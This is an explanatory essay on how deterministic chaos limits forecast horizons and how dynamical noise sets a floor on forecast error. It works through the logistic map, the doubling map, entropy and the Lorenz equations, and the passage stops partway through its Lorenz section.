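# How deterministic chaos limits the reach of forecasts, and how noise changes the limit

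## What chaos is and how a forecast horizon is calculated

Chaos is irregular motion in a system whose laws involve no chance. The same starting point always leads to the same future, but even slightly different starting points soon lead to quite different futures. Because every measurement has some error, a forecast for a chaotic system is useful only for a limited time, called the forecast horizon. This is a week or two for the weather and tens of millions of years for the orbits of the planets. Real systems also receive random pushes, from outside or from details too small to track, and their effect on the horizon varies widely between systems.

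### Laplace and Poincaré on prediction

In *Essay on probabilities*, which grew out of a lecture of 1795, the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence that knew every force in nature and the position of every body at one instant, and that could do the necessary calculation. He wrote that "nothing would be uncertain" for it. On this view, a molecule of air follows as definite a path as a planet, and people speak of probability only because they are partly ignorant. His evidence came from astronomy. Alexis Clairaut had calculated that Halley's comet would pass the Sun around April 1759, and it did so within about a month of that date. Laplace expected humans to keep getting closer to his imagined intelligence, though not to match it.

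A century later Henri Poincaré accepted determinism but questioned the hope of predicting the future. In *Chance*, Poincaré (1908) pointed out that even if people know the laws perfectly, they know the present only approximately. Often that is good enough, because the forecast is then about as accurate as their knowledge of the present. But in some systems a small error at the start produces an enormous one later, and then, he wrote, "Prediction becomes impossible, and we have the fortuitous phenomenon." A cone balanced on its tip will fall, and a breath of air determines which way. Similarly, a difference of a tenth of a degree at some point in the atmosphere can determine which district a cyclone strikes.

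A result can look like chance even though every step leading to it follows a law. Ruelle (1998), in *Henri Poincaré's "Science et méthode"*, notes that Poincaré listed this as one of several sources of randomness, and that scientists rediscovered and justified it only much later. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz did the most to revive it, with three equations published in 1963. In 1986 the physicist James Lighthill apologized to the educated public for telling it that Newton's laws make the world predictable. Angelidis, Makris and colleagues (2025), in *How Far Can We Trust Chaos?*, credit Lighthill with the phrase "horizon of predictability".

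### States, trajectories and the growth of a small error

The state of a system is the set of numbers that fully describes its condition at one moment. A pendulum needs two, its angle and its speed of swing. A weather model of the early 2000s needed more than ten million (Smith, 2003, *Predictability and Chaos*). The path a system takes from state to state over time is its trajectory. A system is deterministic if each state has only one possible future.

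Many systems settle into the same behaviour from different starting points. A pendulum with friction comes to rest at the same point wherever it starts, and a driven clock settles into the same repeating swing. An attractor is the set of states that trajectories from a whole neighbourhood approach and then stay on. It can be a single point, as for the pendulum, or a closed loop, as for the clock. Chaotic systems with friction also have attractors, but the motion on them never repeats. Systems without friction, such as the planets (very nearly), have no attractors, though they can still be chaotic.

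A one-line rule called the logistic map can show how errors grow. It replaces a number x between 0 and 1 with 4x(1 − x), then repeats the step on the result. Suppose the true starting value is 0.300 and a forecaster believes it is 0.301.

| Step | True value | Forecast | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3000 | 0.3010 | 0.0010 |
| 1 | 0.8400 | 0.8416 | 0.0016 |
| 2 | 0.5376 | 0.5332 | 0.0044 |
| 3 | 0.9943 | 0.9956 | 0.0012 |
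| 4 | 0.0225 | 0.0176 | 0.0049 |
| 5 | 0.0879 | 0.0692 | 0.0187 |
| 6 | 0.3208 | 0.2576 | 0.0632 |
| 7 | 0.8716 | 0.7650 | 0.1066 |
| 8 | 0.4476 | 0.7190 | 0.2714 |
| 9 | 0.9890 | 0.8081 | 0.1809 |

The forecast is worthless by the eighth step, but the error grows unevenly before then. Each step multiplies a very small error by the absolute value of 4 − 8x, which is nearly 4 at either end of the range and close to zero in the middle. The error therefore shrinks when the true value passes near 0.5, as it does at step 2.

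The Lyapunov exponent, λ, named after the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov, averages over this unevenness. To find it, follow a trajectory for a very long time, take the natural logarithm of the factor by which a tiny error grows at each step, and average the logarithms. In symbols, if δ(0) is the error at the start and δ(t) the error at time t,

λ = (1/t) ln(δ(t)/δ(0)),

in the limit where the error is infinitely small and the time infinitely long. For the logistic map λ equals ln 2, about 0.69 per step, so an error doubles at each step on average. Eight doublings make 256; in the table the error grew 271-fold, though eight steps are too few for so close a match to be more than luck.

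A system whose state consists of several numbers has several Lyapunov exponents, one for each dimension. A tiny ball of possible starting states stretches in some directions and shrinks in others, becoming a long, thin ellipsoid. The largest exponent measures the fastest stretching, which soon dominates the growth of errors, so "the" Lyapunov exponent usually means that one. If it is positive, nearby trajectories separate exponentially on average, which is called sensitive dependence. The Lyapunov time, 1/λ, is the time in which a very small error grows by a factor of about 2.7.

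### Why chaos needs folding

Exponential growth of a small difference is not enough to make a system chaotic. If one account starts with €1,000 and another with €1,001, both at 10 percent annual interest, the difference between them grows from €1 to about €117 in fifty years. The Lyapunov exponent of this rule is positive (ln 1.1), but compound interest is not chaotic. The balances also grow about 117-fold, so a forecaster who mistook one account for the other would still be wrong by only a tenth of a percent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chaos* (2008) uses the same rule, multiplication by 1.1, as a counterexample to definitions of chaos that require only instability and a lack of repetition.

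Nothing brings the balance of the bank account back down. The logistic map stretches the lower half of its range, from 0 to 0.5, over the whole range from 0 to 1. It does the same to the upper half but reverses it, so 0.3 and 0.7 both map to 0.84. This is much like a baker rolling out dough and folding it back. The philosopher Robert Batterman has argued that chaos requires both stretching and folding. Stretching separates neighbouring states, while folding keeps the motion within bounds and brings distant states together, so that an error soon becomes as large as the quantity the forecaster wants to know.

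Mathematicians and scientists have not agreed on an exact definition of chaos. Many mathematicians prefer Robert Devaney's, which combines sensitive dependence with two conditions on how trajectories fill the space available to them. Most scientists require only a positive Lyapunov exponent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists counterexamples to all the common definitions. For instance, some systems with positive exponents grow without limit, like the bank account. For forecasting, a workable definition is that a chaotic system is deterministic, stays within bounds, never settles into repetition, and has a positive Lyapunov exponent.

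### The horizon formula

Call the initial error δ₀, the difference between the true starting state and the one the forecaster uses. Call the tolerance Δ, the largest error the user will accept. If the error grows as δ₀e^(λt), it reaches the tolerance when δ₀e^(λT) = Δ. Dividing by δ₀ and taking logarithms gives the forecast horizon:

T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ₀).

This is the standard result, and Boffetta, Cencini and colleagues derive it this way in *Predictability*, a long review of the subject. They stress how weakly it depends on the two errors. The dependence is weak because it is logarithmic.

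Suppose errors double every two days. If the initial error is a tenth of the tolerance, it reaches the tolerance after about 3.3 doublings (three doublings multiply it by 8), so the forecast horizon is 6.6 days. If new instruments cut the initial error to a hundredth of the tolerance, the horizon grows to 13.3 days. Another tenfold improvement extends it to 19.9 days. Each tenfold improvement adds the same 6.6 days, however accurate the measurements already were. Doubling the horizon from 13.3 days therefore requires measurements a hundred times more accurate, and doubling it again requires a further ten-thousandfold improvement.

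Poincaré's chapter also contains a non-chaotic example, in which the error grows by the same amount each year instead of by the same factor. Two minor planets whose daily motions around the Sun differ by a thousandth of a second of arc drift apart by one second of arc in three years and by one degree in ten thousand years. Measuring the motion ten times more precisely would let an astronomer forecast ten times as far ahead. His chaotic example is a gas, where if one collision between molecules multiplies a small deviation by a large number A, then n collisions multiply it by A to the power n.

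Halving λ, the rate at which errors grow, would double the forecast horizon, which would help a forecaster far more than better instruments. But λ is a property of the system and does not depend on anyone's skill in measuring it, as *Chaos and Stochastic Models in Physics* (2016) emphasizes.

The formula also sets no upper limit on the horizon, which goes to infinity, very slowly, as the initial error approaches zero. A positive Lyapunov exponent therefore means that longer forecasts need exponentially smaller initial errors, but it doesn't set a time beyond which forecasting is impossible. Angelidis and colleagues cite a convention that nobody can predict meaningfully beyond two or three Lyapunov times, which is best read as applying to ordinary measurements. An error grows 7-fold to 20-fold over that time, so the convention fits a forecaster whose initial error is a twentieth to a seventh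 of the tolerance. A computer that carries 16 decimal digits can follow the logistic map for about 53 steps, or some 37 Lyapunov times, before it loses the last correct digit.

### When the formula holds

The derivation assumed that the error grows exponentially until it reaches the tolerance. This holds only while the error is small compared with the range over which the system moves, so the initial error and the tolerance must both be small. In the table above, the error stops growing after step 8 because the range is only one unit wide and the error cannot exceed it.

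Ignoring this condition can badly mislead a forecaster. Boffetta and colleagues show this with a two-part system. One part turns through a fixed angle at each step and would be perfectly predictable on its own. The other is the logistic map, which perturbs the turning part with a strength of one part in 100,000. The forecaster starts with an error of one part in ten billion, in the logistic map only. The combined system has a Lyapunov exponent of about ln 2, so the formula would give about 27 steps before the error in the turning part's position reaches 0.01.

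The true figure is on the order of a million. The error in the logistic map reaches full size early and then stops growing. After that, the errors it passes to the turning part act like random pushes that partly cancel, so the resulting error grows only with the square root of time. The review compares this to a chaotic asteroid pulling very weakly on two planets. The whole system is chaotic, but the planets remain predictable for a very long time. The formula fails for a related reason in fluid flows with eddies of many sizes, where its exponent describes only the smallest and fastest eddies.

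Smith goes further and doubts that the exponent is of much use to forecasters even in simple systems, because it is an average over infinite time for an infinitely small error, and real forecasts have neither. He imagines a system in which an error halves in nine steps out of ten and grows by a factor of about half a million in the remaining step. Its exponent is the same as that of a system in which errors double at every step, but a forecaster working with it would do well most of the time and then lose all accuracy in a single step. Boffetta and colleagues accept much of this, and devote a large part of their review to replacements for the exponent that allow for errors of finite size and uneven growth. The formula works well where errors are small and grow fairly steadily. Elsewhere it gives a first estimate, which is sometimes very bad, as it is for the turning part.

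### Four sources of forecast error

The initial error is only one of the things that can spoil a forecast, and the others respond to different remedies.

Observational noise is random error in the measurements, such as a thermometer reading half a degree too high. It does not affect the weather itself, but some of it ends up in the initial error because the forecaster estimates the starting state from these measurements. Combining many readings reduces this error, as does a good model, which rules out starting states that could not have produced the earlier readings. Smith reports a proof that even a perfect model and an infinite record of past noisy observations cannot determine the exact present state of a chaotic system, because the observations cannot distinguish it from some other states.

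Dynamical noise acts on the system itself. Each random kick adds a small error that the chaos amplifies, so a forecaster who knew the starting state exactly would still face a finite horizon. A sequence of kicks is called a noise realization, and it matters greatly whether the two trajectories being compared share one. Boffetta and colleagues consider a particle that slides between two valleys while random kicks disturb it. If two particles start close together and receive identical kicks, they draw closer, the Lyapunov exponent is negative, and the motion looks perfectly predictable. If they receive different kicks, they eventually end up in different valleys. The time this takes grows exponentially with the height of the hill divided by the strength of the noise, so it is very long when the kicks are weak. Nobody knows the future kicks, so the comparison with different kicks is normally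 the relevant one for a forecaster.

Model error is the difference between the forecaster's equations and the laws the system obeys. Suppose the starting state is exactly right but one constant in the equations is wrong by a small amount ε. At first, the wrong constant drives the forecast away from the true state. Once the forecast error has grown to roughly the size of ε, the system's sensitivity makes it grow exponentially at the rate λ. Boffetta and colleagues show that the result is much the same as for an initial error of size ε. Better measurements therefore do little to extend the forecast once the initial error is well below the model error.

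That equivalence holds for ordinary small changes in the equations, but the same review gives an exception. The rule that multiplies a number between 0 and 1 by four and keeps only the part after the decimal point is chaotic. The review's example alters this rule over a stretch covering one-twelfth of the range, so that values very near 2/3 are drawn towards 2/3. Trajectories of the two rules coincide until they first enter the altered stretch, but in the long run nearly every trajectory of the altered rule comes to rest at 2/3, so the chaos disappears. A forecaster using the wrong rule would be mistaken about the system's long-run behaviour, and no correction to the starting state would help.

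Forecasting real systems is harder still, because the model and the world do not share the same states. Smith points out that a weather model with a grid tens of kilometres wide represents many different atmospheres, with different futures, by the same numbers, so the model has no "true" starting state. One way around this is to forecast without equations, by finding a past moment when the system was in nearly its present state and seeing what it did next. Sornette and Osorio (2010), in *Prediction*, put the reach of this method at roughly one Lyapunov time, before noise and other complications reduce it. The method needs a system that returns close to its earlier states within the span of the records. The global atmosphere does not, because by the estimate Smith gives, a close repeat would take longer than the expected lifetime of the universe.

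### Forecasts of a trajectory and forecasts of probabilities

So far a forecast has meant a single trajectory, such as a prediction that the temperature in Paris next Tuesday will be 14 degrees. A forecaster can also give probabilities, which stay informative for longer. Werndl (2009), in *What Are the New Implications of Chaos for Unpredictability?*, distinguishes two ways prediction can fail. In the first, the trajectories from the possible starting states have spread so far apart that the forecaster can no longer predict the outcome with the accuracy wanted. In the second, what the forecaster knows about the starting state no longer makes any outcome more or less likely. The second failure usually comes later, and probability forecasts are most useful in the time between the two.

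Forecasters usually make probability forecasts by running an ensemble, which is many forecasts from slightly different starting states or with different noise, and counting how many end in each outcome. Smith shows a 42-hour forecast for 26 December 1999, when a violent storm crossed France. Two single best-guess forecasts were quite unlike what happened, but about a fifth of the 50 ensemble members contained a storm. Smith warns against taking that fraction as a true probability, since neither the model nor the choice of starting states was good enough. The ensemble still gave warning of a possible storm, which the single forecasts did not.

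The members of an ensemble scatter over time until they look like states picked at random from the system's whole history. The distribution of states over that history is called the climatology. It is easy to calculate for the logistic map, where about 20 percent of the values lie below 0.1, another 20 percent above 0.9, and only about 13 percent between 0.4 and 0.6. A forecaster can always give these figures without knowing the present state. Once the ensemble has scattered this far, forecasting with a single trajectory gives twice the mean squared error of forecasting the long-run average every time. Skill ends when the ensemble gives the same probabilities as the climatology, and the Lyapunov exponent alone does not determine when that happens.

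## The doubling map: an exact rule that behaves like a coin toss

Errors grow unevenly in the logistic map, which complicates exact calculation, but they grow evenly in a simpler rule called the doubling map. It takes a number x between 0 and 1, doubles it and drops any whole-number part, so 0.3 becomes 0.6 and 0.6 becomes 0.2. Mathematicians write this as x → 2x mod 1. If y = sin²(πx), each doubling of x applies the logistic map to y, changing it to 4y(1 − y).

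An error in x doubles at every step, whatever the value of x, so the Lyapunov exponent is exactly ln 2. The only complication is the jump where the whole-number part drops out, which sends 0.49 and 0.51 to 0.98 and 0.02. Joining the ends of the range into a circle removes the jump. On the circle, 0.98 and 0.02 are 0.04 apart, which is twice the original distance. No error on the circle can exceed 0.5.

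### One binary digit per step

In binary notation, the digits after the point stand for halves, quarters, eighths and so on, so 0.101 means 1/2 + 1/8, or 0.625 in decimal. Doubling a binary number moves every digit one place to the left, just as multiplying by ten does in decimal notation. The map then drops the whole-number part, which removes the digit that crossed the point. Starting from 0.1011001, the map gives 0.011001, then 0.11001, then 0.1001.

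The leading binary digit of x is 0 if x lies in the left half of the range and 1 if it lies in the right half. A record of which half x occupies at each step therefore reproduces the binary digits of the starting number in order. A forecaster who knows the first 20 digits, a precision of about one part in a million, can predict the first 20 entries of the record but can only guess the 21st. Each step uses up one binary digit, or bit, of the initial knowledge.

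A long history of measurements does little to replace the lost digits. Suppose the forecaster measures x at every step with the same typical error s. The error in a measurement from one step ago has grown to 2s by now, and the error in a measurement from two steps ago has grown to 4s. Optimally combining infinitely many measurements reduces the error in the present state only from s to 0.87s, which extends the forecast horizon by a fifth of a step.

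### The statistics of a fair coin

The starting numbers whose binary digits begin 101 fill the interval from 0.625 to 0.75, one-eighth of the range. Each of the other seven three-digit strings also has an interval of one-eighth, and in general each string of n digits has an interval of length 1/2ⁿ. If someone picks the starting number at random, with all values equally likely, every left–right record of length n therefore has probability 1/2ⁿ, the same as any particular sequence of n fair coin tosses.

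In the long run, the same statistics hold for almost every individual starting number. Half the entries in its record are "left", a quarter of the successive pairs are "left, left", and so on for longer strings. "Almost every" means that the exceptions have a total length of zero, so the chance of picking one at random is zero. Infinitely many exceptions still exist, including every fraction, because the digits of a fraction eventually repeat. For example, after the first step, 0.3 cycles through 0.6, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8 for ever.

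A computer usually stores only about 53 binary digits of a number. Each step of the doubling map shifts one digit out, and the computer fills the empty place with a zero. A program that applies the map directly therefore reaches exactly 0, usually within 60 steps, and stays there, whatever the starting number.

### Entropy, and where the randomness comes from

Entropy measures how uncertain an outcome is. If the outcomes have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy in bits is the sum of −pᵢ log₂ pᵢ. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit, and a toss of a coin that lands heads 90 percent of the time has 0.47 bits. The 2ⁿ equally likely records of length n have an entropy of n bits, so the doubling map produces one bit per step.

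Measuring x more finely does not raise this rate. If we record which quarter of the range x is in, the first entry gives two bits, but each later entry adds only one, because the previous entry already fixed one of its two binary digits. With 1,024 cells, the first entry gives ten bits and each later entry also adds one. The Kolmogorov–Sinai entropy of a system is the highest rate that any division into cells can give. For the doubling map, it is one bit per step, or ln 2 in natural units, which equals the Lyapunov exponent.

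Cecconi, Falcioni and Vulpiani explain this link with a thought experiment in *Complexity characterization of dynamical systems through predictability*. Someone wants to send a colleague a long chaotic trajectory from a one-dimensional map, keeping the error below a fixed tolerance. The sender transmits the rule and the starting state, then a correction whenever the colleague's error reaches the tolerance. A higher λ means more frequent corrections. Over a long run, the message averages λ/ln 2 bits per step, regardless of the tolerance or the precision of each correction.

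The physicist Joseph Ford drew a more radical conclusion from this steady demand for information. In *How random is a coin toss?*, Ford (1983) complained that physicists since Laplace had presumed that the probabilities in classical physics follow from deterministic laws, without showing how. His own account used algorithmic complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that prints a given string of digits. A very short program can print a million alternating 0s and 1s. Most strings have no such shortcut, because there are too few short programs to print them all. Fewer than one string in a thousand has a program more than ten digits shorter than itself.

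In *Algorithmic Chaos*, the computer scientist Vitányi summarizes how Ford applied this to the doubling map. With probability one, a starting number picked at random has digits so patternless that no computable method can predict the next one better than a coin toss. The left–right record consists of those digits, so nobody can predict it either, even from a complete record of the past. To forecast n steps correctly, the forecaster has to supply about n digits at the start, and applying the exact rule only reads them out.

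Vitányi accepts the conclusion but doubts that it needs complexity theory. Picking the starting number at random is the same as tossing a fair coin for each of its digits, so the map unsurprisingly produces coin tosses. The objection is a good one, and it applies beyond the doubling map. Cecconi and colleagues cite theorems by Brudno and White showing that almost every trajectory of a chaotic system has a complexity per step equal to the Kolmogorov–Sinai entropy, even where the equations contain no visible digits. But in a deterministic system, this information can come only from the rule and the starting state. Chaos explains how details too small to measure can determine large outcomes, but not why those details are random.

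### The floor that noise puts under the error

In the doubling map without noise, a forecaster can always buy one more step with one more digit. Suppose that a random kick now follows each doubling:

x(n+1) = 2x(n) + σξ(n) mod 1,

where the ξ(n) are independent random numbers with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and σ sets the strength of the noise. The forecaster knows the rule but not the kicks, so the natural single forecast leaves them out. At each step the existing error doubles and a new kick adds to it. The kick is independent of the existing error, so on average the two neither reinforce nor cancel each other, and their mean squares add. If V(n) is the mean squared error after n steps,

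V(n+1) = 4V(n) + σ², with V(0) = δ₀².

After one step this gives 4δ₀² + σ², and after two steps 16δ₀² + 4σ² + σ². After n steps,

V(n) = 4ⁿδ₀² + σ²(1 + 4 + … + 4ⁿ⁻¹) = 4ⁿδ₀² + σ²(4ⁿ − 1)/3.

After the first few steps the −1 is negligible, and V(n) is close to 4ⁿ(δ₀² + σ²/3). In the horizon formula, the noise therefore has the same effect as increasing the initial error from δ₀ to √(δ₀² + σ²/3). The table gives the number of steps before the typical error, √V(n), reaches a tolerance of 0.25, the average distance between two points picked at random on the circle. The calculation ignores the upper limit of 0.5 on the error, but this matters only in the last step or two.

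| Initial error δ₀ | No noise | σ = 10⁻⁹ | σ = 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 8.0 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 17.9 | 17.9 | 17.7 |
| 10⁻⁹ | 27.9 | 27.7 | 18.7 |
| 10⁻¹² | 37.9 | 28.7 | 18.7 |
| 0 | no limit | 28.7 | 18.7 |

Without noise, cutting the initial error from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁹ lengthens the horizon from about 18 steps to 28. With noise of strength σ = 10⁻⁶, the same improvement adds one step, and knowing the starting state perfectly would add almost nothing more, because the effective initial error cannot fall below σ/√3, or about 0.58σ. Noise makes almost no difference when the initial error is well above this floor, as the top row of the table shows.

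The floor lies below σ because the kicks begin only after the first doubling. The first kick therefore has the same effect as an initial error of σ/2. Later kicks have less time to grow, so the second is equivalent to an initial error of σ/4 and the third to one of σ/8. The first kick alone accounts for three-quarters of the eventual squared error due to noise.

This changes if errors grow slowly. When each step multiplies an error by a constant a, the same calculation gives a floor of σ/√(a² − 1). For a = 1.01 that is about 7σ, because dozens of kicks add up before the chaos has amplified the early ones much. A given amount of noise therefore matters more, relative to the initial error, when the chaos is weaker.

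Noise of this kind doesn't change the exponent λ. The distance between two trajectories that receive identical kicks still doubles at every step, because the doubling map stretches equally everywhere. In maps that stretch unevenly, noise can change λ.

### Telling chaos from noise in a record of measurements

The doubling map and a tossed coin can produce the same record, so a researcher who has only the record cannot tell which produced it. More detailed measurements would help, and in *Chaos or Noise*, Cencini, Falcioni and colleagues examine how much. They use the ε-entropy, which is the information a system produces per unit time when someone observes it with resolution ε.

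To estimate the ε-entropy, h(ε), a researcher divides the range into cells of width ε and records which cell the system occupies at regular intervals τ. The researcher then counts how often each "word" of m successive cells occurs and calculates the entropy H(m) of these words. The quantity [H(m+1) − H(m)]/τ measures how uncertain the next cell remains when the previous m are known, and it converges to h(ε) as m increases.

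For the doubling map, h(ε) is one bit per step, and smaller cells do not change it. In a sequence of independent random numbers between 0 and 1, the earlier numbers do not help predict the next. With 1,024 cells, each number therefore supplies ten bits, and each halving of the cells adds another bit, without limit. In general, as ε shrinks, the ε-entropy of a chaotic system levels off at the Kolmogorov–Sinai entropy, while that of a noisy system keeps rising. The doubling map with noise shows both behaviors, producing about one bit per step while the cells are much wider than σ, with the rate starting to rise when they become narrower.

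In principle, a researcher needs only to keep reducing ε, but in practice the data run out. With cells of width 1/2ᵏ and words of two entries, the doubling map can produce 2ᵏ⁺¹ different words, and a record of 100,000 readings cannot contain more than 100,000 of them. This limits k to about 15, or ε to about 3 × 10⁻⁵, so noise of strength 10⁻⁶ would leave no trace in the estimate. Each halving of ε doubles the number of readings needed. For an attractor of dimension D, it multiplies the number by 2 to the power D, so the number soon becomes impractically large. A researcher who knew the rule could find the noise much more easily by comparing each reading with twice the one before, but the problem arises when nobody knows the rule.

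Cencini and colleagues demonstrate this with two maps that they designed to look alike. One is chaotic, has no noise and multiplies errors by 2.4 at each step. The other copies its shape with 10,000 short line segments, each with a slope of 0.9, so small errors shrink and the map is not chaotic without noise. They added random kicks of up to 10⁻⁴ to this second map. They then measured how fast an error of a given size grows in each map, using different noise realizations for the two trajectories they compared in the noisy map. The growth rates were practically the same for errors larger than 10⁻⁴. Below that size, the rate stayed at ln 2.4 in the chaotic map but kept rising in the noisy map as errors got smaller.

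Data can look irregular without chaos or noise. Cencini and colleagues also added 10,000 regular oscillations with different frequencies and random starting phases. Over 100,000 readings, the sum looked like a random walk and had similar ε-entropy behavior. The regularity would show up only in words (sequences of successive readings) longer than the number of oscillators, and no realistic record contains enough repeated words of that length.

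These difficulties decided a dispute over a real experiment. In 1998 Pierre Gaspard and colleagues reported about 150,000 successive positions of a small particle in a liquid. Such particles jitter as molecules hit them, which is called Brownian motion. The ε-entropy of the record rose in proportion to 1/ε² as ε became smaller. Gaspard's group assumed that the liquid was deterministic. The ε-entropy of a deterministic system can never exceed its Kolmogorov–Sinai entropy, so under this assumption a positive value at any resolution implied that the molecules moved chaotically.

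Cencini and colleagues reply that the argument depends on its assumption, because pure noise gives the same 1/ε² law. So do some deterministic systems without chaos. In the "wind-tree" model, a particle bounces among fixed square obstacles scattered at random. Nearby trajectories do not separate exponentially, yet the particle wanders much as it would in a liquid. Three of Gaspard's critics, Dettmann, Cohen and van Beijeren, estimated that distinguishing this model from a chaotic one would take at least 10³⁴ measurements for a typical liquid. Cencini, Cecconi and colleagues (2008), in *Role of chaos for the validity of statistical mechanics laws*, explain that such wandering requires only that the particle's velocity varies within limits and soon becomes unrelated to its earlier values. Chaos can bring this about, but so can random kicks, scattered obstacles or a large number of regular oscillators.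 The criticism succeeds because motion without chaos could have produced the same record, although the molecules may well move chaotically.

Cencini and colleagues propose calling a signal deterministic or random over a given range of scales, rather than overall. The doubling map with weak noise is an example of what they call noisy chaos, which looks chaotic on large scales and random on small ones. Cecconi and colleagues find the reverse, chaotic noise, in a common kind of random number generator, which multiplies by a large whole number N where the doubling map multiplies by 2. With N = 16,807, each step reveals about 14 new bits. Read to three decimal places, the output looks like independent random numbers, and the ε-entropy levels off only when the cells are narrower than about 1/N.

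A forecaster using the doubling map usually doesn't need to know whether there is noise below the resolution of the instruments. According to the table, noise with σ as large as the initial error shortens the forecast's reach by only a fifth of a step, and weaker noise shortens it by even less. The uncertainty matters when deciding whether to pay for better instruments, because their benefit depends on noise that the present ones cannot detect.

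### Werndl on deterministic and random descriptions

Werndl (2009), in *Are Deterministic Descriptions And Indeterministic Descriptions Observationally Equivalent?*, shows that deterministic and random descriptions often make the same predictions. Her definition of observational equivalence requires both descriptions to allow the same observations and to assign the same probability to every sequence of them. It also assumes, realistically, that an observer can distinguish only finitely many states, so several true states look the same.

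Her examples mostly use the baker's map, a reversible relative of the doubling map. The doubling map loses information about the past, since 0.3 and 0.8 both become 0.6. The baker's map doubles the horizontal coordinate of a point in a square in the same way, but moves the discarded binary digit to the front of the vertical coordinate, so an observer who knew the point exactly could run the map backwards. It also describes the position of a particle that bounces off several mirrors and returns repeatedly to the same square. An observer who notes only whether the particle is on the left or the right still sees a perfect coin toss, so the loss of digits is not what makes the doubling map's record look random.

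Coin tosses no longer describe the doubling map adequately when the observer records x more finely. If the observer records which quarter of the range x is in, x can move from the first quarter only to the first or the second. The recorded quarters form a Markov process, a random process in which the probabilities for the next outcome depend only on the present one. Werndl proves that, under mild conditions, no process with independent outcomes, like coin tosses, can match a deterministic system at every resolution. Markov processes can match many deterministic systems, however fine the resolution. These systems include the baker's map, certain billiards, the logistic map and the equations Lorenz published in 1963, observed at regular intervals. *On the Observational Equivalence of Continuous-Time Deterministic and Indeterministic Descriptions* (2013) extends the results to systems observed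 in continuous time.

Werndl also makes the replacement in the other direction, constructing for any random process a deterministic system that produces the same observations. Each state of that system lists everything the process has done and will do, and the rule moves one place along the list. She calls this a cheat, and says it is unknown whether every random process has a deterministic counterpart that avoids it. She also points out that the equivalence holds for some systems that aren't chaotic. Turning a circle by a fixed irrational fraction of a revolution at each step is regular, but any division of the circle into a finite number of cells leaves at least one cell with more than one possible successor.

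John Winnie argued in 1998 that evidence can still favour determinism. If better instruments keep revealing several distinct states where earlier ones showed only one, and each new level of detail requires a new random description, then we have a reason to believe the single deterministic description that covers all the levels. In *Evidence for the Deterministic or the Indeterministic Description?*, Werndl agrees if there is no limit, even in principle, to how accurate observations can become. But she objects that, for the instruments that exist now, a random process with states finer than they can resolve would produce the same series of discoveries.

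She also rejects Patrick Suppes's view that the evidence leaves the choice open whenever the predictions agree. A description can gain indirect support from a theory that also explains other things. Data from animal breeders support Darwin's account of natural selection, although breeding is artificial, because his general theory covers both. Similarly, a random description that follows from a well-confirmed theory has an advantage over a deterministic one that follows from no theory, even if both fit the observations equally well. This argument is persuasive, but it makes the choice depend on physics as a whole rather than on the data in hand. The equivalence also depends on more than mathematics, since someone has to decide which observations count as possible.

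The exact doubling map and its random counterpart give the same forecast horizon, provided that both have the same resolution. The range of the map can be divided into about a million cells, one for each string of 20 binary digits. The matching Markov process shifts the digits by one place at each step, and a coin toss sets the new last digit. Someone who knows the present cell can predict the next 19 left–right entries with certainty and none after that. A forecaster who uses the exact map and knows 20 digits of the present state can predict the same number.

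### Do random models forecast any better?

The philosophers Vadim Batitsky and Zoltan Domotor argue that when a deterministic model of a chaotic system fails, replacing it with a random one seldom helps. They hold that chaotic systems would be unpredictable even to forecasters with unlimited resources, and that random models, though successful in some cases, generally have the same limits as deterministic ones. They conclude that failed forecasts need not count against a theory, and that scientists should judge it partly by mathematical analysis, which can show when the system itself causes the failure.

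Their claim about unlimited resources depends on what "unlimited" means. Without noise, the horizon formula implies that a sufficiently accurate measurement allows a forecast to any chosen date, though no measurement of finite accuracy allows a forecast for all time. With kicks of strength 10⁻⁶, even the exact starting state allows a forecast of only about 19 steps.

For the doubling map, a coin-toss model gives each half of the interval a 50 percent probability at every future step. An ensemble that uses the exact rule and starts from a state known to 20 digits predicts the correct half with certainty at first, then also falls back to 50 percent. The coin-toss model never does better than this ensemble, and for many steps it does much worse. Adding noise to the ensemble is still worthwhile when the system itself is noisy, because the members then spread out as fast as the real errors grow,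 but the noise does not restore the lost digits of precision.

Random models are more useful for systems with a fast part that nobody can follow in detail. In the two-part system that Boffetta and colleagues studied, a forecaster interested only in the turning part could replace the chaotic part with suitable random numbers and get nearly the same growth of error with much less calculation. A perfect deterministic model would do at least as well, but one is seldom available.

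Cecconi and colleagues regard the freedom to choose between chaotic and random models as an advantage. Their main example is fully developed turbulence, where suitable random processes imitate the flow's statistics at all but the finest scales. This is compatible with Batitsky and Domotor's claim, because imitating these statistics is easier than predicting where a particular eddy will go.

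## The Lorenz equations: how the horizon depends on the starting state and the model

In the doubling map, every error doubles at each step, so one number describes error growth in every forecast. Error growth is less regular in most chaotic systems, including those in which Lorenz noticed it.

In 1961 Lorenz, a meteorologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wanted to see part of a run of a twelve-equation weather model in more detail. He restarted the model with numbers typed from the earlier printout. After two simulated months, the new figures looked nothing like the old ones. The computer stored six decimal places but printed only three, so he had typed 0.506 where the first run had 0.506127. The two runs agreed at the start, but the difference between them doubled about every four simulated days. The rounding error was about one part in 4,000, and twelve doublings, which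 take about 48 days, are enough to make an error of that size as large as the quantity itself.

### Three equations for a heated fluid

Lorenz then looked for simpler equations that behaved in the same way, and in 1963 he published a set of three:

dx/dt = σ(y − x)

dy/dt = x(ρ − z) − y

dz/dt = xy − βz

The Lorenz equations are a drastic simplification of the equations for a thin layer of fluid heated from below. According to *Bitwise efficiency in chaotic models*, researchers now use them less to study fluids than to illustrate chaos. In the heated layer, warm fluid rises, cools and sinks again, forming rolls. *A Hybrid Quantum Solver for the Lorenz System* gives the usual meanings of the variables: x is the intensity of the circulation, y the temperature difference between the rising and sinking currents, and z the departure of the vertical temperature profile from a straight line. The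 sign of x shows which way the rolls turn. The constant σ measures the fluid's viscosity relative to its ability to conduct heat, ρ measures how strongly the layer is heated, and β depends on the shape of the rolls. The standard values are σ = 10, ρ = 28 and β = 8/3.

With these values the rolls could turn steadily in either direction, at x = y = ±8.5 and z = 27, but neither steady state is stable. A trajectory spirals outwards around one of them, taking roughly 0.7 time units per loop, until it swings across to the other and starts again. The number of loops on each side varies irregularly. The path looks like the two wings of a butterfly in three dimensions.

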